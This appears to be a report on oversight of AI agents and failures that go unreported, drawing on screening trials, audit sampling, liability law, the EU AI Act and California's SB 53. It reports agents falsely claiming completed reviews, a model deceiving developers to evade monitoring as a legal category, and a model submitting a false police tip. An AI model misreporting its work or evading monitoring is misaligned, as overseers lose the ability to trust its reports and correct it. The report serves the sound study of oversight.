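The sample has to be random, because people who choose what to check tend to pick work that already looks odd. The result applies only to the system and mix of work sampled, so a new model or harder tasks call for a new audit. At $10 a check, an auditor who catches half the faults would need to check 600 cases and find none, at a cost of $6,000, to show that the fault rate is below 1%. That may be worthwhile for an agent that will do 100,000 similar tasks, but not for one that will do 1,000.

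### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

Some missed faults show up later. Breast screening programmes count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. A Swedish trial used this count to test AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women, randomly assigned to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

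The AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and rated its risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that mammograms rated low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those rated high risk went to two. An interim analysis, reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, found that this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The danger was that the single radiologist would miss a cancer to which the AI had given a low score.

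The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

Some interval cancers grew after the screening, so they were not misses. Random assignment accounts for this, because about as many new cancers should have grown in each group, and nobody had to decide which cancers a better reader would have seen. The method also avoids a weakness of audits, in which a second radiologist might overlook the same faint cancers as the first.

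The improvement looks larger when measured by sensitivity, the share of cancers that the screening found, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 versus 262), but the number of interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the other 65 might have appeared at the next screening or after the two years, and some might never have caused symptoms. The interval cancer rate is therefore a better guide to what a clear result means for the woman who receives it.

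The trial tested the AI and the radiologists together, so it does not show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk mammograms. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives some idea by applying an AI to 13,896 past examinations, including 1,254 from women with cancer. The AI gave the lowest of ten risk scores to 23.9% of the women without cancer and 2.1% of those with it. A lowest score reduces the odds of cancer by about 91%, which is strong evidence but does not rule cancer out. Of the 26 cancers with that score, radiologists had found only three at screening. The other 23 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings, so having radiologists read the lowest-scoring mammograms would have caught few more cancers unless they did better than the original readers.

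Organisations that use agents could also trace later failures to the unflagged tasks that caused them, and compare two oversight procedures by assigning tasks to them at random. This would cost less than an audit, but the harm would happen before anyone learned from it. A wrong figure in a report that nobody checks again might never be found. The comparison would also need many tasks, since even a trial with more than 100,000 women could not distinguish a 12% reduction from chance.

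### Planting faults

Many airports test whether their screeners notice threats by inserting pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the system makes threats less rare and tells screeners how they did, both of which should help them find real threats. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few of the planted images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

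Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the planted images. In a separate check, 51 screeners rated how realistic a sample of 600 of these images were. They judged that 34% either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in trays but only 8% for images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of threats. The 88% could then overstate the share of real weapons they would find.

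The study did not measure whether planted images help people detect real threats. In Becker and colleagues' laboratory experiments, added targets helped people find more of the same target without making them search more thoroughly. Planting only one kind of fault may therefore leave overseers no better at finding others.

Making faults more common also increases false alarms. In the mammography study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists without AI found 81% of the cancers when half the women had cancer. When the same mammograms were first read in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists found 61%. But radiologists correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women in the study, compared with 98% in ordinary screening. The difference in how common cancer was may not explain all of this, because the study readings also had no effect on any patient's treatment.

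In oversight of AI agents, a fault planted before the automatic checks run shows whether they flag it, while one planted afterwards shows whether the reviewer finds it without a flag. Faults planted after the checks can also be used to estimate the share of faults a reviewer finds, which is needed to interpret a sampled audit. If an auditor finds 10 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate is that they find half of such faults, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

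Planted faults must not reach real use. Anthropic prevented this in its test of permission prompts by changing only the text that testers saw. Planting faults covers only those that somebody has imagined, so it could not have covered most of the incidents that Wu reviewed.

### Reports that state what was checked

An agent that reports "done" leaves the overseer to guess what it checked. A coverage statement lists what the agent checked, what it did not check, and the evidence for each claim. For a code review, the agent might report that it read 14 of 15 files, did not open the one that handles refunds, and ran the tests, none of which covers a cancelled order. The overseer then knows that the lack of reported problems with refunds is not evidence that the refund code works.

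The agent should not be the only source of this statement, since agents in Smyth and colleagues' experiment often claimed to have completed reviews when they had not. A separate program could compare the list of assigned files with the record of what the agent opened. This would reveal unopened files, but not whether the agent understood what it read.

Many systems provide an activity trace, a log of the agent's steps. Before comparing this kind of log with a redesigned display, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people use it to supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead, but only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that gave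 the number of items in a shopping cart as three when there were only two.

A second study compared three ways of summarising the trace with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The list directed attention to whether the answer met the requirements, which may explain the better result. But each design was tested on different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks paired with the list may have been easier. When the answer was wrong, participants also took longest with the list, at about nine minutes.

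Participants particularly valued seeing what the agent had failed to find. One preferred the list because "it showed what it seemed to be unable to find", whereas the other designs suggested unfounded confidence. The final display therefore used a question mark for requirements the agent could not confirm and a cross for those the evidence contradicted. People who recognised a wrong answer did so in about 230 seconds with this display and 271 with the usual log, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants still accepted as many wrong answers with the new display as with the log, and did so with more confidence.

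A coverage statement can reassure people when they should look more closely, since a tick may mean only that the agent thinks it has met the requirement. One participant was "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search" because there was no way to check. It would help to link each tick to evidence from outside the agent and to list the unchecked items first.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

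Overseers can also avoid relying on a system's silence by making their own judgement before they see its output. In a breast screening study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so the lack of an AI warning could not lead them to dismiss a suspicion. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than the conventional procedure.

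The drawback is that the person has to do the whole job. The Swedish trial saved 44% of the reading work because it used the AI's score to set how many people looked at each case. An organisation that wants to save work could use the judge-first procedure on a random sample of cases and measure what the person and the AI each miss.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose a person finds 40 faults in the sample and an automated checker finds 35, including 28 of the person's 40. The checker found 70% of the faults the person found. If it found 70% of all faults, there are 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50 in total. Together they found 47, so about three remain. This calculation assumes that their misses are independent. If some faults are hard for both to find, more than three remain.

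Reviewers can write down two or three likely faults to test for before they open an agent's code or see whether the checks passed. This would directly address a problem in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where participants who missed a defect had usually never tested a specific risk. The procedure has not been tested with agents, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention procedures that force people to think before relying on an AI only as a subject for future research.

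### Should software do the routine reviewing?

All these methods need human attention, which some companies now consider too unreliable for routine approvals. In a Next Web article, Eric Brandwine of Amazon's security team says that people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well but soon do "a poor job". He compares them with nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, describes a similar move towards security work that AI leads and people oversee.

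Amazon limits what each agent may do with several layers of automatic rules. Some forbid destructive actions outright, some cap each agent's permissions, and others depend on the task and what the user wants. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for a related safeguard, in which monitors watch an agent as it works and either stop it or call a person. It recommends the strictest monitoring for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, such as financial transfers.

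Amazon and Google sell AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in oversight that does not slow agents down. Brandwine's argument also rests on experience and analogy. But Anthropic's experiment supports it for permission prompts, since the automated checker stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. For such decisions, requiring human approval of every action would probably make people less safe.

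The objection to an automated checker is that its silence must be verified too. The makers of the Royal Majesty's autopilot foresaw that an officer might lose interest in watching a system that never failed, and they suggested in their manual that the next step was to automate the supervision as well. The ship's position alarm was already a simple automatic supervisor, but it stayed silent throughout because it relied on the same readings as the system it was checking. Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm people with flags or miss critical failures.

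An auditor can test all the layers of checkers at once by taking a random sample of the finished work that none of them flagged, so there is no need for an endless series of checkers checking checkers. If 300 sampled cases are clean, they give the same upper limit on the rate of missed problems whether there is one checker or five. People who no longer approve routine actions would have time for these audits, and planted faults could show whether they were still paying attention.

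Audits must cover more cases as the checkers improve. To show that fewer than 1% of unflagged cases are faulty, an auditor has to check 300 of them and find no faults. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are faulty takes 3,000 such cases, or 6,000 if the auditor notices only half the faults. People perform worst at this kind of search, where they go through thousands of sound cases to find one or two faults.

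## Who is held responsible today for a failure the system did not report?

When a fault that the system did not report causes harm, people often blame whoever was overseeing the system, even if that person had little chance of noticing. The law divides responsibility differently. Most incident-reporting rules apply only once somebody knows about the failure, but negligence law can also hold people responsible for what they should have found out.

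### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame, even though designers and managers may have had more control over what happened. Elish compares this to the way the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology.

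One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed, then jammed and let cooling water drain away. By Elish's account, the pipes that should have supplied replacement water had been closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

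The operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that led to the shutdown. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

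Rules can have the same effect. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the autopilot has officially worked correctly, so only the pilot is left to blame. Users of a coding agent are in a similar position when its instructions tell them to review every change.

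Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had also traced them to the software. An overseer may therefore get less blame when a system gives no sign of trouble than when it gives a confusing one.

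Elish illustrates the idea with a few famous accidents, and she studies blame in American culture, not legal liability. Her cases show how blame can fall on the wrong person but not how often it does.

### How mock jurors judged a radiologist

In a randomised experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might assign blame. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. One of the five versions did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

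| Brain bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | Just over 56% |
| **AI also missed the bleed** | 50% |
| **AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate** | About 33% |
| **AI found the bleed** | Nearly 75% |

The AI's silence gave the radiologist little protection. With at most about 260 people in each version, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. Knowing the false omission rate, the probability that there is a fault when the AI is silent, made a much larger difference.

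Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. That would explain why they forgive a radiologist who contradicted the AI, but less obviously why they forgive one who agreed with it. Jurors who learn that the AI has a low false omission rate could also conclude that the radiologist had good reason to accept its result, or that the bleed was hard to see.

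These results suggest that "the system didn't flag it" is a weak defence for an overseer who relied on the system's silence, unless there is evidence of how often unflagged work was faulty. Auditing a sample of that work could provide the evidence, but it could also hurt the defence. Jurors who heard that 16% of unflagged work was faulty might ask why nobody had checked it.

Jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who missed something the AI had flagged than on one who missed something the AI had also missed. A radiologist worried about lawsuits might therefore spend more time on flagged scans and less on the others. Students in the prescribing experiment shifted their checks towards the flagged medicine even without the threat of a lawsuit.

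In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, the AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist then missed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality is unknown (AJMC, 2026). Both experiments used hypothetical cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together.

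### Negligence in the United States

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a jury typically hears competing experts and decides whether the doctor acted reasonably. The legal standard used to depend closely on what doctors customarily did, but it now depends more on what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances.

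Tacconelli and colleagues also asked people to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. American adults rated how reasonable the decision was, out of 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting the advice scored 5.45 and rejecting it scored 4.74. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the scores were statistically equivalent, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. German doctors, who serve as court-appointed experts in such cases, also judged rejecting standard advice more harshly than accepting it.

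Following the AI's advice therefore never looked clearly worse than rejecting it. But this AI always gave an explicit recommendation. An overseer who relies on silence may never make a visible decision, and jurors might not judge a failure to check the same way they judge a deliberate choice of treatment.

A defendant can be negligent without having known about the problem. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and a tanker's propeller made a hole in it. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank. The court held the barge's owner partly responsible for the loss. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. The threshold rule for checking silent work uses much the same comparison.

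Following common practice is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tug owners supplied radios at the time. By the same reasoning, a company that never audits work its agents don't flag could not defend itself solely by showing that its competitors don't either.

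Negligence law gives organisations a reason to look for unreported failures, but normally nobody enforces it until someone has suffered harm, traced it to a fault and sued, so many unnoticed failures will never reach a court. Many US courts also refuse compensation for purely financial losses outside a contract, so a customer who loses money through an AI agent's error may have to rely on the terms of service. Employers are generally also liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the employer may pay the damages even when an overseer takes the public blame.

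### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties in advance for developers (which it calls providers) and deployers. The four articles most relevant to silence cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or law enforcement, or as safety components of products like medical devices. These articles would usually not cover a coding agent that repairs an ordinary web service.

| Article | Who has the main duty | When the duty begins | Applies from |
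|---|---|---|---|
| **14: human oversight** | Developer | During design | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| **26: monitoring in use** | Deployer | When use begins | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| **72: monitoring after sale** | Developer | When the system goes on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| **73: serious incidents** | Developer | When someone learns of an incident | 2 August 2026 |

Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the dates as the EU amended them in July 2026. The 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems and the 2028 date to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

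Articles 72 and 73 already apply, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so it is unclear how much authorities can enforce before December 2027. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), a company that lawfully sells a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model after that date without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design.

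Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. A result such as "no bleed found" is clearly an output, but a problem that an agent leaves out of its report may not be. Being aware of the bias may also not change behaviour much. Students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, but still missed most of the errors the system did not flag.

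Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). Deployers must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, so the amount of checking depends heavily on those instructions. If the instructions only require the deployer to respond to alerts, it could arguably comply without ever examining an unflagged case. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must also stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

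Article 72 comes closest to requiring someone to look for unreported failures. It requires developers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. The effort must be proportionate to the risks, and the data may come from deployers or other sources. Article 72 does not expressly require developers to audit unflagged cases. A developer that collected only complaints and alerts could miss most failures, as the ChatGPT conversations studied by Potts and Sudhof suggest.

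The European Commission's *Article 73* depends much more on somebody noticing the failure. It requires a developer to report a serious incident immediately after establishing that the system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. None of these deadlines starts if nobody becomes aware of the incident, and the duty to investigate begins only after the report.

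An incident counts as serious only if it leads to certain kinds of harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights, so a defect that has not yet caused such harm does not count, even if the deployer knows about it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that reports of serious incidents should create an early warning system for the authorities. Authorities can use these reports as a warning of further harm from a fault that somebody has found, but they learn little from them about hidden faults.

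A separate rule covers the most powerful general-purpose models, including those that run many agents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires their developers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents. This duty has applied since August 2025. Tracking incidents involves more than waiting for a complaint, but the duty covers only serious incidents, so it would not cover an ordinary false report of success. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a developer to avoid finding out about incidents.

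### When the overseer has little real control

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that appointing an overseer is enough. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects common assumptions about oversight, including that a system will hand control to a person when it meets a case it cannot handle. The EDPS points out that a system may not detect that it has reached its limits, and that even one that does may carry on if nobody designed it to ask for help.

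Overseers cannot always use the authority they have on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much support each person would receive. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An adviser in that position would be easy to blame for a wrong decision.

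The EDPS says organisations should not use overseers as scapegoats. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS would ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures gave so little help. When a system does not report a failure, the corresponding questions would be why it did not and whether the overseer had any realistic way to find the fault.

The EDPS also warns about reviewing only a sample of decisions. Reviewers may discover a harmful decision only after it has taken effect, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. It therefore recommends giving affected people ways to appeal and report problems. Its paper offers no legal interpretation, so it does not settle what Article 14 requires.

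### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless or knew about the defect. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones.

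A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This is difficult if an AI system produced no error message and the manufacturer holds the records. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

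The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. A silent failure will seldom be an obvious malfunction. Claimants may get more help from a further presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. They then have to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can challenge any of these presumptions with evidence.

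Under the directive, an overseer's failure to intervene does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective diagnostic system misses a tumour and a doctor misses it too, the manufacturer can't reduce the patient's compensation by pointing to the doctor, although national law may let it recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital. This rule works against Elish's moral crumple zone.

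However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used solely for professional purposes, and data used even partly for such purposes. A business therefore cannot use the directive to recover sales it lost because its agent wrongly reported that a deployment was healthy. The directive itself does not require anyone to search for hidden defects, although liability gives manufacturers a reason to do so. Victims normally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

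### Incident reports in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers who discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

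These deadlines run from discovery, so, as under Article 73, the duty to report does not begin while an incident remains unknown. The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of or tampering with its parameters. An agent that skips a file and claims to have reviewed it would fall well outside this definition.

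One kind of reportable incident is almost by definition a silent failure. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The incident is reportable even if no one is injured, but if the model succeeds in evading its monitoring, the developer may have no evidence that it happened.

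The law partly addresses this for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify critical safety incidents and manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. They therefore need some process for finding incidents, but the law largely leaves its design to them and does not specify how often they should check work that no monitor has flagged. The Office of Emergency Services must also give the public a way to report incidents, so the state can learn of an incident before the developer reports it.

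## How should an oversight protocol assign responsibility for unreported failures?

Most legal duties to report a failure begin only when somebody discovers it, so an organisation has to decide for itself who should look for failures. It could hold the overseer, the deployer or the developer solely responsible for every unreported failure, and there is a serious case for each option.

### Three candidates

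The argument for holding the overseer responsible is that a person who alone answers for the result can't leave the checking to anyone else. The overseer is also often the last person who can stop a bad result from reaching a customer, and usually knows what the work is for. Adding people can weaken this sense of responsibility. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies a framework for human oversight to a hiring system with two designated overseers. Writing down the two roles revealed a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them. A second person also may not catch more faults. In an experiment included in Skitka's report to NASA, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated monitor failed to announce.

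The deployer, however, decides how much work each overseer gets. If one person oversees 200 tasks in an eight-hour day and a careful check takes ten minutes, that person can check at most 48, and the other 152 go out unchecked however alert the overseer is. Only the deployer can hire more overseers, give the agent less work or take away its permission to delete data. The deployer also keeps the money that light checking saves, so making it pay for failures means it bears the costs of light checking as well. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding people for accepting AI output quickly.

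The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it can do the most to reduce the miss rate. It trains the agent, which affects both whether the agent notices a fault and whether it reports one. It can test a model on thousands of planted faults, and one improvement reaches every customer. It can also search transcripts on a scale that no customer could match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had reached the internet.

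But a developer can't measure everything. The chance of a fault when the system reports nothing depends on how hard the customer's work is, and a developer may never learn that a customer's filter is blocking alarms. Developers also use contracts to pass responsibility to customers. One of Anthropic's customer agreements makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose, including where human review is appropriate. A clause like this can settle who pays for a failure, but it doesn't help the customer find the faults.

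### Does accountability make people check more?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the main argument for holding the overseer responsible. Students worked in a flight simulation with an imperfect automated monitor. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable for anything. Holding students accountable for their response speed or how well they tracked a target did not bring the same benefit.

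It therefore matters what overseers are held accountable for. A company that judges them by how quickly they clear a queue should not expect them to catch more faults that the system doesn't report, even if it also says they are responsible for quality.

The experiment also made checking easy because, as in the earlier flight simulator, students could find the fault by looking at the gauges. Accountability gave them a reason to look, but it could not have helped them find a fault that the gauges didn't show.

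The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in simulated flights with electronic cockpit displays. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots already answer for their aircraft. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this finding came only from a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

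*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes its results in terms of people who "perceived themselves as accountable". An organisation can assign responsibility in a job description, but it can't be sure the person will feel responsible. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, notes that most research on accountability is about people dealing with other people, and surprisingly little is about people working with automation.

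*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, concluded that people tend to think more carefully when they expect to explain how they reached a decision than when they expect others to judge only the outcome. If so, an overseer who has to show what they checked may do better than one who only gets the blame when something goes wrong. In the experiments reviewed, though, accountability meant expecting to explain oneself to somebody, which is different from paying for damage months later.

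### What can an overseer fairly answer for?

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for successful oversight, three for monitoring and two for intervention:

- **The information is available.** Signs of the problem reach the overseer in time. A report that says only "done" hides the file that the agent never opened.
- **The overseer can detect it.** A warning on line 900 of a log is available, but few people will notice it.
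- **The overseer can interpret it.** Someone who sees that a refund has increased a customer's bill has to realise that this is an error.
- **The overseer is able to act.** This takes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation.
- **An intervention is feasible.** An agent that deletes a database in one second leaves no time to stop it.

These are conditions for oversight to work. That a person should answer only for what they could notice, understand and change is a further, moral claim. The claim is reasonable, because blaming someone for a fault they had no means of finding does nothing to prevent the next one. Gaube and colleagues also warn against giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and say that overseers can become scapegoats.

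This principle does not excuse an overseer who never looked. "Could notice" must include whatever the overseer would have noticed by doing the checks they had agreed to do and had time for. The principle also makes someone else responsible when a condition fails. The deployer should explain the workload if the overseer lacked time, and the developer should explain the log if it did not record which files the agent opened.

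Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight needs at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or others look for patterns over many tasks and redesign the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A miss rate is a pattern over many tasks, so an overseer who sees one task at a time cannot easily measure it.

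### Dividing the duties

None of the three parties can prevent every kind of unreported failure, but one party is best placed to prevent each kind. The division of responsibility below combines the evidence on silence with these conditions for oversight, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| What the silence means | Who must prevent a failure | Who must look for one | Record to keep | Who answers for a lapse |
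|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing is wrong** | No failure to prevent | Deployer, by auditing a random sample | Number of cases audited and faults found | Deployer |
| **Nothing checks for this kind of fault** | Deployer, by listing the faults that matter and the check for each | Deployer, through the same audit | List of faults with and without a check | Deployer, or the developer if it overstated what its checks cover |
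| **A check missed the fault** | Developer of the check | Developer of the check, by planting faults | Miss rate and false alarm rate for each kind of fault | Developer of the check |
| **The agent found the fault and did not report it** | Developer of the agent, through training | Developer of the agent, by comparing reports with logs | Share of reports that leave out a problem the agent had recorded | Developer of the agent |
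| **The message never arrived** | Whoever runs the alert channel, usually the deployer | The same party, by sending test faults | Dated log of test faults sent and received | The same party |

A deployer that writes its own tests counts as their developer. A programmer who works alone with a coding agent is both deployer and overseer, and has to take on the duties of both or accept the risk.

The "nothing is wrong" row is there because nobody can tell from silence alone that it applies. A deployer that claims its unflagged work is sound should support the claim with an audit.

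The overseer is responsible for carrying out specified checks. For the person with 200 tasks a day, the deployer might require 30 ten-minute checks, which take five hours and leave three for dealing with flags. In each check of a coding agent's work, the overseer could confirm which version of the software is live, open any file that the agent's log shows it did not read, and test for one likely fault they wrote down beforehand. The overseer needs the authority to reject the work or stop the agent without asking a manager. If flags take up the whole day, the overseer records which checks they did not do, and the deployer decides whether to release the unchecked work.

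An overseer is responsible for skipping an assigned check, recording a check they did not do, or ignoring a problem they noticed, even one outside the assigned checks. They are not responsible for missing a fault that those checks could not have revealed.

Overseers may follow the list without thinking. Letting them choose one risk to test makes the check harder to do by rote, and planting faults can show whether they are still paying attention.

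Some parts of this division have better support than others. Experiments support holding overseers accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, and Dissanayake and colleagues' results support asking them to test a specific risk. Yang and colleagues' automated checker showed that comparing reports with logs is practical. The right-hand column, however, rests on judgements about fairness and incentives. Someone who thinks deployers can't afford audits, for example, might assign them to the developer, which could recover the cost through its prices.

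A company may prefer not to audit its system, because a bad result could hurt its defence in court. The protocol should therefore treat a missing audit record as a worse lapse than a bad result that the company acted on.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message on the form: "I may have information regarding this case". The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

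| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could have known about the tip |
|---|---|---|
| **18 July** | The model submits the tip | Anthropic, by examining the run, and anyone who read the website's spam |
| **9 September** | Anthropic publishes the results of its search of 481 million transcripts | The same people |
| **Late September** | Anthropic finds the tip | Anthropic knows |
| **7 October** | Anthropic notifies the police | The police know and find the tip in their records |
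| **9 October** | Anthropic publishes a report on unintended actions by its models | The public can read about it |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date Anthropic notified the police, which was 81 days after the model submitted the tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

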